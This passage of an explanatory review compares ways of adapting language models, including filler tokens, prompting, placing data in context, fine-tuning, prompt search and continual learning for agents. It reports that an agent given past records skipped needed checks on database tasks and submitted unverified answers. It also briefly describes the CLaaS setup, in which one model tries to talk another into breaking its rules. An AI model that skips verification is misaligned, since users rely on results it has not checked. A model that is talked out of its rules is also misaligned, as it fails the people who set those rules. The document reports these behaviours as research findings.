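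Either half could therefore learn most of what the new languages required. The run with a frozen encoder shows that the encoder's vectors already contained much of the necessary information in a form the decoder could learn to use. Models with other designs did poorly when their encoders were frozen. Parakeet, whose decoder receives the audio one short frame at a time, reduced its error rate only from 55.7% to 53.5%. w2v-BERT has no decoder, and a new output layer on its frozen encoder still got 77.6% of characters wrong.

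The run with a frozen decoder is harder to interpret, because Qwen's trained encoder may have done nearly all of the transcription. When Zolkepli trained all of w2v-BERT, which had only a simple output layer to turn the encoder's vectors into letters, its error fell to 12.7%, lower than Qwen's. A trained speech encoder can evidently do almost all of the transcription itself.

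## Why input methods depend on how the model was trained

Adding a row of dots between a question and its answer helps some frozen models a great deal and does nothing for others. The dots contain no information about the question, so an encoder that adds them cannot be doing any of the task. The difference between models seems to come mostly from their training, which makes dots a good test of whether input methods work by themselves.

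### Pausing before the answer

Filler tokens have no content, but each one gives the model another position at which it can attend to the question and compute before it answers. The model processes these positions in parallel at each layer, so filler makes the computation wider but not deeper. Written reasoning also makes the computation deeper, because the model chooses each token and then reads it back in at the first layer.

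*Think before you speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) trained models with up to a billion weights to use a special pause token. During pretraining, the initial training on general text, the token was inserted at random in a tenth of the positions. During fine-tuning, 10 or 50 copies followed each question. With pauses in both stages, the larger model beat an ordinarily trained one on eight of nine tasks. Its score was 18 points higher on finding answers in a passage, but only one point higher on school math problems, at 8.5% compared with 7.5%. With pauses only in fine-tuning, the gains were smaller and appeared on about five tasks, and the math score fell. Giving the ordinary model periods as filler did not improve its results.

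*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) found that even training with filler can fail, though it can also help. The task was to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to a multiple of ten in every column. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. With 12 numbers of three digits each, a small transformer scored 100% with filler dots and 66% without them, even though the one without dots trained for five times as long.

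Pfau and colleagues got this result only by mixing the dots with examples in which the sum of every pair was written out. Each sum can be computed independently, so the model can use each dot for one pair, and its next layer can search for a third number that completes it. Training on dots alone gave about 71% accuracy on slightly longer lists, no better than using no dots. Worked examples in which later steps depended on earlier ones did not help either, because computations that run in parallel cannot wait for one another's results.

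Tests of commercial models at the time were consistent with this. Pfau and colleagues cite earlier findings that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without it, and *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* reports the same for GPT-3.

### Filler in newer models

Many newer models benefit from filler tokens without any known training on them. Irrelevant numbers raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on competition math from 45% to 51%. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* found no such gain for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o. It also tested whether the wording of the prompt caused Opus 4.5's gain. Accuracy was 45.8% when the prompt mentioned filler but didn't include any, and 50.4% when it included filler without explaining it, so the gain came from the tokens themselves.

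*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) compared 13 models, using the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested models with public weights. In all three studies, the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

| Model | Task | No filler | Filler | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
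| GPT-4o | Arithmetic | 15.0% | 14.2% | *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Arithmetic | 43.2% | 56.8% | *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Arithmetic | 53.2% | 31.8% | *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Competition math | 46.1% | 53.3% | *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Four-digit multiplication | 71.8% | 81.8% | Baherwani and colleagues |
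| Qwen3-235B | Four-digit multiplication | 69.6% | 69.2% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3 | Systems of equations | 31.1% | 61.0% | Brauer and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | Systems of equations | 18.4% | 36.4% | Brauer and colleagues |

Brauer and colleagues also examined the filler positions. They asked the model for sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, and used its output layer to find which number each internal vector favored. The first atomic number appeared most strongly at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both atomic numbers were usually still present but the sum was missing.

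To check that the model uses these vectors, they took pairs of simpler questions, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, that differed only in the fact to recall. They copied the keys and values at the dots from one question into a run on the other. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. Dots placed before the question did not help, as expected, because each position in the model can attend only to earlier ones.

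Nobody knows exactly what in training makes filler useful. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, tested saved versions of OLMo-2 13B from different points in its training. On a set of science questions, adding 64 line breaks as filler lowered accuracy through more than 90% of pretraining and raised it slightly only near the end. During instruction tuning, accuracy stayed about one percentage point higher with the line breaks than without them. That is only about 12 of the 1,172 questions, but the change from harm to benefit suggests that the ability to use filler develops during training.

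Model size doesn't explain which models benefit from filler. In the same study, 64 spaces raised the accuracy of a model with 1.7 billion weights by ten points, while in Brauer and colleagues' tests, a Qwen model with 480 billion weights gained four points on a spelling task and nothing on addition. Reinforcement learning for long reasoning isn't necessary either, since DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 benefit without it. Baherwani and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-235B to use filler, but neither reinforcement learning nor supervised fine-tuning produced a lasting benefit.

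### Facts that examples cannot reach

Training can also determine whether a model can use what it already knows to answer a prompt. Suppose a model has learned many facts about landmarks and receives the prompt "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon,". To answer "Greece", it has to infer from the examples that each landmark is followed by its country, and then recall the right fact. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) call this contextual recall and test whether learning the facts is enough for it.

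Researchers trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on invented data, with 256 subjects and eight kinds of fact about each. In the training text, 80 connecting tokens separated each subject from a fact. The order of these tokens followed a statistical pattern specific to that kind of fact, much as "is located in" suggests a place. After pretraining, the transformer recalled facts well when it received the connecting tokens, but its accuracy on bare lists of subject-fact pairs was close to zero.

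Vasudeva and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on lists that used only half of the subjects, and it learned to complete lists for the other half too. The fine-tuning data contained no facts about those other subjects, so the network must have learned them in pretraining. According to the researchers, fine-tuning taught the network a new way to access its knowledge, by inferring the kind of fact from the examples instead of from the connecting tokens. Fine-tuning also worked when the lists differed from the test format by keeping one to five connecting tokens, too few to identify the kind of fact reliably.

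Even before fine-tuning, a different input could have retrieved the facts. An encoder could have identified the list as being about countries and output "Parthenon" followed by the connecting tokens for countries. But the encoder would then have made the inference that the test was meant to measure. Bare examples could work only if the network made that inference itself, which it had not learned to do in pretraining.

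Large language models may not need a separate fine-tuning stage for this, because ordinary web text is full of lists and tables, whereas the small network had never seen a list of pairs before fine-tuning. The experiment still shows that a failed prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, and that a modest change to the weights can make a whole class of prompts work. Instruction tuning did something similar for the base models that misspelled words when answering oddly tokenized questions.

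### From a prompt to a trained habit

Step-by-step reasoning began as an input method. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues found that models solved more problems if the prompt contained examples with the reasoning written out. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues then got a similar effect by adding only "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) reports average improvements of about 40% and 36% in these two studies.

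*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) describes how developers then used training to build step-by-step reasoning into the weights. In a method called STaR, a model writes out its reasoning for many problems, developers fine-tune it on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and the process repeats. Developers later used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers and leaves the model to find reasoning that produces them. The resulting reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they reply, even if the user doesn't ask for one.

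By June 2024, the phrase had stopped helping in at least one set of tests. Vaugrante and colleagues tried it on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with 750 questions they had checked by hand, and found an average improvement of 0%. Newer models often reasoned in steps without it. GPT-4o's replies averaged 531 characters without the phrase and 931 with it, but were equally accurate.

Training cannot be the whole explanation, because the phrase also didn't help GPT-3.5, which often answered without reasoning. The new study also used different questions from the original ones. Some prompt tricks may never have helped much. An earlier study reported a 115% improvement from emotional phrases such as "This is very important to my career", but Vaugrante and colleagues calculated from its results that the average improvement was 2.58%.

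Ku's experiment is a better test of whether wording still affects reasoning models. It used 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with three kinds of prompt. The plain prompt only asked for the answer. The detailed one told the model to act as an expert instructor and prescribed a method for analyzing the argument and eliminating wrong choices. The third told it to reply with only a single letter.

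| Model | Plain | Detailed | Letter only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% |

None of the eight models Ku tested showed a significant overall difference between prompts. The strongest models had almost no room to improve, but wording also made little difference to the two small, lowest-scoring models, which had plenty. In individual sections, the only significant result was that the detailed prompt slightly lowered Gemini's logical reasoning score, which could be chance among so many comparisons. On a separate test of only 77 questions, the small Llama model's score had ranged from 53.2% to 70.1% depending on the prompt. This difference disappeared with more questions, so small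 tests can make a model look much more sensitive to wording than it is.

When Ku switched off the thinking phase in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, accuracy fell by up to eight points. Reasoning therefore still helps these models, but training has made it unnecessary to ask for it. A prompt that demands a single-letter answer, which would leave an older model no room to reason, now restricts only what the model writes after it has finished thinking.

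### Sensitivity to format

Ku varied the instructions but always asked multiple-choice questions. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) varied the question format in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*. They rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false statements, fill-in-the-blank sentences, and open questions, with three wordings of each. A model counted as solving a question in one format if it got at least two of the three wordings right.

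GLM4-9B, a model with nine billion weights, solved only 12.08% of the questions in all four formats, and fine-tuning on all four raised this to 19.61%. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions alone mostly improved multiple-choice scores. Rewriting about 30% of the training questions in every format often produced most of the gain, so the variety of formats seems to matter more than the amount of training.

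Part of the improvement came from the model solving more questions. Liu and colleagues report that the share of questions it solved in all four formats rose by 62%. Among questions it solved in at least one format, that share rose by 35%. The difference implies that the model solved about 20% more questions in at least one format.

These figures probably overstate sensitivity to format. A model can get a true-or-false question right half the time by guessing, and multiple-choice options provide hints that an open question doesn't, so a model that fails the open version may never have known the answer. Human reviewers also judged that about 8% of the rewritten questions they checked no longer had the intended answer. The tested models are much smaller than the best current ones.

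Larger models can still react strongly to format, at least when they have to answer immediately. Baherwani and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of multiplication problems right without filler but almost none when the filler was a list of animals or fruits. With these lists, the model usually wrote long replies instead of using the short answer format, so the failure is little evidence about whether it could still multiply. Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic accuracy fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with filler for no known reason, though similar filler improved its results on competition math.

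For models that reason before they answer, the best recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, where the best models' scores fell by more than ten points when they had to be right on every try and on close variants. The drop reflects both sensitivity to changes in the question and random variation between tries, and most of the errors involved pictures. Overall, the evidence suggests that the wording of instructions now has little effect on strong reasoning models on questions like the LSAT's, while the form of the data can still have a large effect. Reasoning probably explains some of this, since a model that writes before it answers can put the question into a more convenient form itself.

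### What it costs to make an input work

A prompt reported to replace fine-tuning may be effective because of an earlier change to the model's weights. Goyal and colleagues' pause token adds only 1,024 numbers to a model with a billion weights, but they had to include it in pretraining on 200 billion tokens to make it useful. A user who types dots into DeepSeek V3 pays for only a few extra tokens because its developers have already paid for the training. Changing the weights still costs money, though the cost per user is small when millions of people share the model.

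Genewein and colleagues' soft prompts on untrained networks with random weights are only a partial exception, because the researchers had to train the prompts instead.

A prompt can therefore substitute for further training, but whether it does depends on the training the model has already had. The same kind of prompt can start or stop helping from one model to the next. Filler did nothing for GPT-4 but helped Claude Opus 4.5. Instructions to reason step by step produced large gains in 2022 but made no measurable difference to GPT-5.

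## The same data placed in the context or trained into the weights

A developer who has a trained model and a fixed set of documents or examples can put the data in the model's context or fine-tune the model on them. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, derive a limit on how much fine-tuning can add. They measure the value of data by the bits saved when the model predicts an answer. If the data raise the probability of the right answer from 1/8 to 1/2, they save two bits, because −log₂(1/8) is 3 and −log₂(1/2) is 1. For either method, the expected saving is

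information stored about the answer + prior repair − decoding loss.

Prior repair is the benefit of correcting the model's general expectations, such as what form the answers take. A context can provide this benefit even if it contains nothing about the particular answer. The decoding loss is how far the model's predictions fall short of the best predictions possible from the information it has stored.

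When the data fit in the context, a transformer stores all of them, so it can lose information only when decoding them. Fine-tuning on the same data can recover at most what decoding lost. Suppose the data could save at most two bits per question, and the frozen model saves one and a half. Fine-tuning can then save at most another half bit per question on average. It may also do worse than putting the data in the context, because it can lose information both when storing the data and when using them.

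### Reversing a fact

Suppose a model is fine-tuned on the sentence "Orla Venn composed *The Glass Orchard*", in which both the composer and the piece are invented. The model learns to continue "Orla Venn composed" with the title, but it often can't answer who composed *The Glass Orchard*. Training raised the probability of the title after the name, but not of the name after the title. Lukas Berglund and colleagues documented this failure and called it the reversal curse. If the sentence is in the context instead, the model can attend from the title in the question to the sentence and find the name there.

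Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two methods on several sets of invented facts, mostly with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model might have answered questions about real facts from its pretraining, but it scored near chance on the invented ones until it received the data, so any improvement came from the data.

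One set was Berglund and colleagues' collection of fictional celebrities, with 3,600 training examples. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description, and the model had to choose the matching name from four options when given the description. With the whole set in its context, it was almost always right. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model always favored names that had followed a description in training, which were wrong answers to these questions. The score therefore reflects a learned bias as well as a failure to reverse the facts.

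Context had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning on a hundred comparisons between nonsense things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The model had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". A third set tested whether the model could draw a conclusion from two statements, such as inferring from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance on this set, perhaps because word associations are enough for some forms of argument, but putting the statements in context did much better.

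### Facts that support one another

Real knowledge is more connected than a list of separate facts. To imitate those connections, Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties and relations, and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, so "dogs are mammals" became "gruds are abmes". They wrote 2,200 short articles about this world and tested models on rephrased facts, reversals, inferences from several facts, and categories about which the articles gave only one fact.

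Context still did better overall, but by a smaller margin, and it helped very little with the one-fact categories. Fine-tuning now did better than chance on reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts give the model another way to reach the answer. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, which makes "eagles are a type of bird" more likely. The reversal curse therefore seems to be weaker for facts that are part of a larger body of knowledge.

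The two methods sometimes received different amounts of text. For the largest datasets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the context, because many facts appeared more than once and the model performed worse with longer contexts.

Lampinen and colleagues also combined the methods. They prompted a model to rephrase and reverse each training sentence, then gave it the whole dataset and asked it to write out everything that followed from each document. Fine-tuning on the original data plus these inferences worked much better than fine-tuning on the original data alone, and often better than placing the original data in context. In the example above, the model would write "*The Glass Orchard* is by Orla Venn", and training on that sentence would supply the missing direction. The inferences add no new facts about the invented world, but they make the existing ones easier to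 use, which the researchers connect to the theory of usable information. The model makes the inferences once, before training, instead of every time someone asks a question.

### Learning an invented grammar

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, found that fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on a different kind of task, learning a formal language. A formal language is a set of strings that fixed rules can produce. In one of the languages they used, one symbol turns into 31 or 123, another turns into 65 or 645, and higher rules arrange such pieces in different orders.

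Such languages make a fair test because no model knows them from pretraining, and a program can check whether a string is valid. The models need no instructions, which they might interpret differently. Researchers can also change one rule at a time to control how much a test language differs from the training language.

Fine-tuned models and models with examples in their context receive different inputs, so the probabilities they give to a string are hard to compare directly. Ghosh and colleagues instead tested whether each model assigned higher probabilities to valid strings than to strings with one mistake. The score, called AUC, is the chance that a random valid string ranks above a random invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

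They tested 18 models with up to 13 billion weights. With enough training strings, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. With at most 32 strings in the context, model family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Fine-tuning also scored higher in most models when both methods used the same number of strings, and its lead grew with more strings. In a few models, including Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, putting the strings in the context worked nearly as well.

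When Ghosh and colleagues changed between one and five rules of the grammar, the two methods did about equally well, and both did well only on the language closest to the original. Fine-tuning was therefore better for learning the training language, but no better for generalizing to other languages. This may not hold for ordinary text, since fine-tuning also did better outside the training distribution on MNLI, a test of whether one English sentence follows from another. Ghosh and colleagues note that MNLI may have been in some models' pretraining data, and that the boundary of its distribution is unclear.

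### Rewriting a prompt after failures

A program can also use a fixed set of examples to write better instructions, which then go into the context in place of the examples. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) does this for a frozen model. It starts with a simple prompt and runs the model on three training problems. It records the model's reasoning, tool use and any comments from the evaluator, such as an error message or a list of documents a search missed. A language model reads this record, diagnoses the failures and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same three problems, GEPA scores it on a larger set and adds it to a pool, from which it picks the next prompt to improve.

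GEPA chooses which prompt to improve from those that score best on at least one problem, favoring prompts that lead on more problems. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore remain a candidate if it is the only one that solves some problem. GEPA does this because a search that always improves the prompt with the best average score tends to get stuck.

One of these prompts was for a system that answers questions by searching Wikipedia twice. The original prompt only told the model to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first result. The rewritten one told it to use the second search to find what was still missing. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

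Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the weights. In GRPO, the model tries each problem several times, and training raises the probability of attempts that score above the average for that problem and lowers the probability of the others. The table gives test scores for Qwen3-8B.

| Task | Original | GRPO | GEPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA: questions that need several articles | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
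| IFBench: precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| HoVer: finding the articles to check a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA: getting help without revealing private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025: competition math | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math: math problems | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |

GEPA scored about 6 points higher than GRPO on average and 19 points higher on HotpotQA, which Agrawal and colleagues round to 20. It also needed up to 35 times fewer attempts at problems. That ratio comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts and GRPO made 24,000. But GRPO left the model slightly worse at IFBench than before, so the ratio doesn't show how many attempts successful training would have needed.

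The two methods also learned from different information. On HotpotQA and HoVer, where GEPA had its largest leads, the evaluator's feedback to GEPA listed the documents the system had failed to find, while GRPO received only a score.

### Stronger training

GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA, which suggests that the training was too weak to support a general conclusion. The training used LoRA and at most 150 problems per task. Agrawal and colleagues also tried GRPO with full fine-tuning on a version of HoVer, and GEPA's lead was about the same. But they note that other projects have used up to hundreds of thousands of attempts.

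A later study by some of the same researchers, including GEPA's first author, trained for longer. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) compared GEPA, reinforcement learning and a combination that alternates between them, again with Qwen3-8B. The two tasks were predicting the output of computer code and a harder version of HoVer.

| Method | Code output | Harder HoVer |
| --- | --- | --- |
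| Original model | 22.8% | 2.6% |
| GEPA | 30.2% | 10.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.4% | 19.7% |
| Both, alternating | 43.7% | 22.9% |

This time, reinforcement learning clearly won. On the code task, it had made about 280,000 attempts when the methods were compared, nearly 12 times as many as GRPO made in the earlier study. Starting it with GEPA's best prompt made almost no difference to the final scores, which were 41.5% and 19.3%. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the training eventually taught the model what the prompt contained. Alternating between prompt optimization and weight training worked better because the prompt and the weights adapted to each other. In a separate test, when they paired the weights from the combined method with a prompt optimized for the original model, accuracy on the harder HoVer task fell from 21.2% to 17.9%.

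*Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) compares prompt search with DPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The paper also introduces a version of prompt search that generates many prompts, then tests only some of them on the full validation set. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks.

| Model | Original | DPO | GEPA | Zhou and Cheng's best method |
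| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.4 | 21.0 | 21.3 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.4 | 40.0 | 43.0 | 45.7 |

Prompt search did better on average, but DPO made only two passes over data from at most 150 questions per benchmark. Zhou and Cheng also did not give the methods equal amounts of compute. The results suggest that a good prompt can beat a small amount of preference training, but they don't show what more training could achieve.

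Gains from prompt search can also come from matching the answer format. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on the math test MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8%. Its prompt included instructions to write only the final answer in a box and to give exact values instead of decimals, so many answers that had nearly matched the answer key now matched it. The higher score is useful to someone who needs that format, but it is little evidence that the model got better at math.

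Prompt search also needs a minimum number of model calls. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) reports that GEPA returned its original prompt unchanged in 71% of runs with 250 calls, but in only 5% with 1,000 calls.

### What decides the winner

The amount of data matters because fine-tuning usually keeps improving with more examples. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with an invented procedure that resembles calculus and turns, for example, 3x² into 5x⁴. With few examples, placing them in the context generally worked better than fine-tuning. Adding more examples to the context hardly changed the results, while fine-tuning improved steadily. Chlon and Huang found a similar pattern when predicting air pressure on airfoils. With data from 128 designs, a trained model beat an in-context learner in every run, but with 32 designs the in-context learner won two runs out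 of three. Since these were different models, the amount of data may not be the only reason.

Lampinen and colleagues probably favor context, and Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuning, because they tested different kinds of generalization. Reversing a comparison or combining two facts uses logic that the model learned in pretraining, so the context only has to supply the facts. The rules of an invented grammar are new to the model, and the test strings follow the same rules as the training strings, so training on many examples helps. Context is therefore likely to do better when a model must apply a familiar skill to new facts, and fine-tuning when it must learn a new pattern from many similar examples.

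Detailed feedback favors changing the prompt over changing the weights, at least early on. A reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most one bit per attempt. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from methods like GRPO, because no attempt scores above the average. Tiwari and colleagues showed this with a puzzle about finding a path through a network, which the original model almost never solved. With reinforcement learning alone, the model made almost no progress for about 250 steps. When reinforcement learning was combined with GEPA, it began to succeed after about 50, because text feedback identified where each path went wrong and GEPA could put the lesson into the prompt.

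Putting data in the context works less well when the data are far from anything the model knows. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, accuracy with the data in context fell considerably. Ghosh and colleagues found that models were worst at learning a grammar from context when its strings used tokens that had hardly appeared in pretraining, while fine-tuning was much less sensitive to the choice of tokens. The model's ability also matters. With a smaller Gemini model, context did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on some tests, including inferences from several facts.

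## Adapting over many tasks: context, weights or both

A developer with a fixed set of documents can choose between context and training once. An agent keeps producing new data. It is a model that works through tasks in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. It can learn something from each task that helps with the next, such as where a company stores its records. Continual learning means improving in this way without losing what was learned before. A frozen model can do this only if a program saves notes or records and later puts them back into its context.

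### The saxophone argument

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that notes are not enough for a language model to learn a job. He imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at her first mistake and writes instructions for the next, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel says nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however much the teacher improved the instructions, yet users have no other way to teach a language model. People get better at a job by practicing it and noticing many small things, much of which is hard to write down.

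Patel spent more than 100 hours trying to get models to help with his podcast and found that they adapt within a session. After he rewrote several bad paragraphs of an essay, a model's suggestions for the next ones improved, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Summaries saved only part of it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often undid an improvement because its summary had left out the reason for it. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does.

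Many developers nevertheless build agents with frozen weights and a memory of past attempts, lessons or procedures. An agent can use a note on the next task, whereas training usually takes many examples. People can also read and correct notes. Patel's experience within a session partly supports this approach, because the model did learn from its context, and a complete record might have kept what the summary lost. A reply, *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, argues that the limits he describes exist only for people who don't use the technology fully.

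The analogy works best when the model lacks the skill. A beginner on the saxophone can't do what the notes describe, but a language model has already had a lot of practice at writing, programming and searching. It may only need to know how a particular editor or company wants things done.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) measured how well current agents perform with frozen weights and a memory that persists between tasks. It has 120 tasks from fields such as finance and law, each with five levels that build on earlier work, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second try after a failure. None of the systems updated its weights, so the scores can't show whether training would have helped. An agent can also fail a level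 because the work is hard, and it then can't attempt the later levels.

### One model in four environments

In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (November 2026), Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues directly compared context and training, using Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion weights, on 109 tasks in four environments. The tasks were 22 problems in the xarray code library, 21 file-management jobs in a set of simulated apps, 22 measurements in a text-based laboratory, and 44 faulty queries to a financial database.

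Only the model's first 16 attempts at each task counted toward its score. It then adapted to the results and learned from further attempts before moving to the next task. A higher score therefore means that earlier tasks helped with later ones. Mirtaheri and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tasks in five different orders.

In the context method, the model received up to about 76,000 tokens of complete records of earlier attempts, including its actions, the environment's responses and the final feedback. Of the four rules tried for choosing records, the best kept only successful attempts and stopped adding records once the space was full.

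They updated the weights by training a LoRA module with either GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Agrawal and colleagues compared with prompt search, or self-distillation. In self-distillation, a copy of the model receives a successful attempt or feedback in its context, and the model learns to match the copy's predictions without seeing that attempt or feedback. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

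| Method | Code | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Self-distillation alone | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO alone | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context alone | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Context alone raised the average by more than 20 points and GRPO alone by about eight. Adding GRPO to context gained only another 2.2 points, and that gain is uncertain. It ranged from 0.4 to 6.7 points in four of the five task orders, and in the fifth the combination did slightly worse than context alone.

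Training helped more when the context was less well chosen. One rule kept failed attempts as well as successful ones and stopped adding more when the space was full. Under that rule, GRPO raised the average from 43.5% to 49.8% and helped in every environment and task order. Adding self-distillation raised the average under two of the four rules and lowered it under the other two.

GRPO trained on only 32 attempts per task, or about 1,400 in the database environment, which was the longest. By comparison, reinforcement learning had made about 280,000 attempts when Tiwari and colleagues found that it beat prompt search. In the database environment, GRPO alone did slightly better than context alone. The context was also running out of room there. Under the rules that kept failed attempts, it held records of at most about 19 of the 43 earlier tasks by the end. Training might therefore do better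 than context over hundreds of tasks, but this experiment was too short to show it.

### Fewer look-ups and fewer checks

With earlier attempts in its context, the model didn't have to explore each environment again. It almost stopped looking up documentation in the simulated apps, and it spent fewer turns reading code in the library and looking around the laboratory. Its successful attempts also became shorter, so failing less often doesn't fully explain the change.

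But the model also skipped checks that a new task still needed. On the database, it increasingly submitted a corrected query without running any query first. An agent can safely reuse what it knows about how a database is organized, but it can't tell from earlier tasks whether its answer to a new one is right.

Adding GRPO partly restored the checks while look-ups stayed low. Database querying fell at first, then rose back toward its original level. The model also became more likely to run the same test before and after editing code, and to read data back after its last change in the apps. If checking improves an attempt's chances of success, GRPO should make the model check more.

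In one task, the model had to split a $119 electricity bill equally among four people. In one attempt with context alone, it asked each of the three roommates for $31.25 and submitted its work. In one attempt after GRPO, it asked for $29.75, read the requests back and then submitted. All 16 attempts with GRPO passed, compared with 10 without it. The model read the data back in only 44% of the attempts with GRPO, so the extra checks can't account for all of the improvement.

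Checking doesn't help if the model can't recognize a wrong result. On one database task, the model with context and GRPO ran a query in every attempt but passed only 2 of 16. In one attempt, its flawed query returned a plausible total of 9, and the model submitted it unchanged.

Mirtaheri and colleagues say they haven't established what caused the higher success rates. Their analysis of restored checks also mostly uses a context that kept failed attempts, where GRPO helped most, rather than the combination that scored 51.6%. They hypothesize that self-distillation did worse because the copy acting as teacher also relies on extra information in its context and may pass on the habit of skipping steps.

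### Experiments with other winners

In Fallah, Naihin and colleagues' *CLaaS* (2026), training the model by self-distillation worked far better than putting examples in its context. Qwen3-8B had to follow a set of complex rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them, changing its attacks as the defense improved. Across 100 scenarios, Qwen3-8B followed the rules in 27.2% of cases without any adaptation, 24.1% with examples in the context and 75.2% after self-distillation. On scenarios it had not yet seen, the scores were 28.3% with context and 61.2% with self-distillation.

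The model could already read the rules, so the problem seems to have been that it did not follow them reliably, and examples of old attacks did not fix this. The amount of training may also explain why self-distillation did so well here and so badly in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment. Fallah and colleagues kept each attempt available for up to 50 updates, while Mirtaheri and colleagues made three updates per task. However, *CLaaS* covers only one kind of task.

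*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compared eight methods on tasks that arrived in stages, mostly with Qwen3-8B. In one test, the model had to learn to use tools, then answer financial questions, then answer biology questions. GEPA, the prompt search that learns from written feedback, improved the model's financial answers by almost 40%, but nearly all of this gain disappeared during the biology stage. Only one method, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the model close to its previous version, ended with all three scores at or above their starting points.

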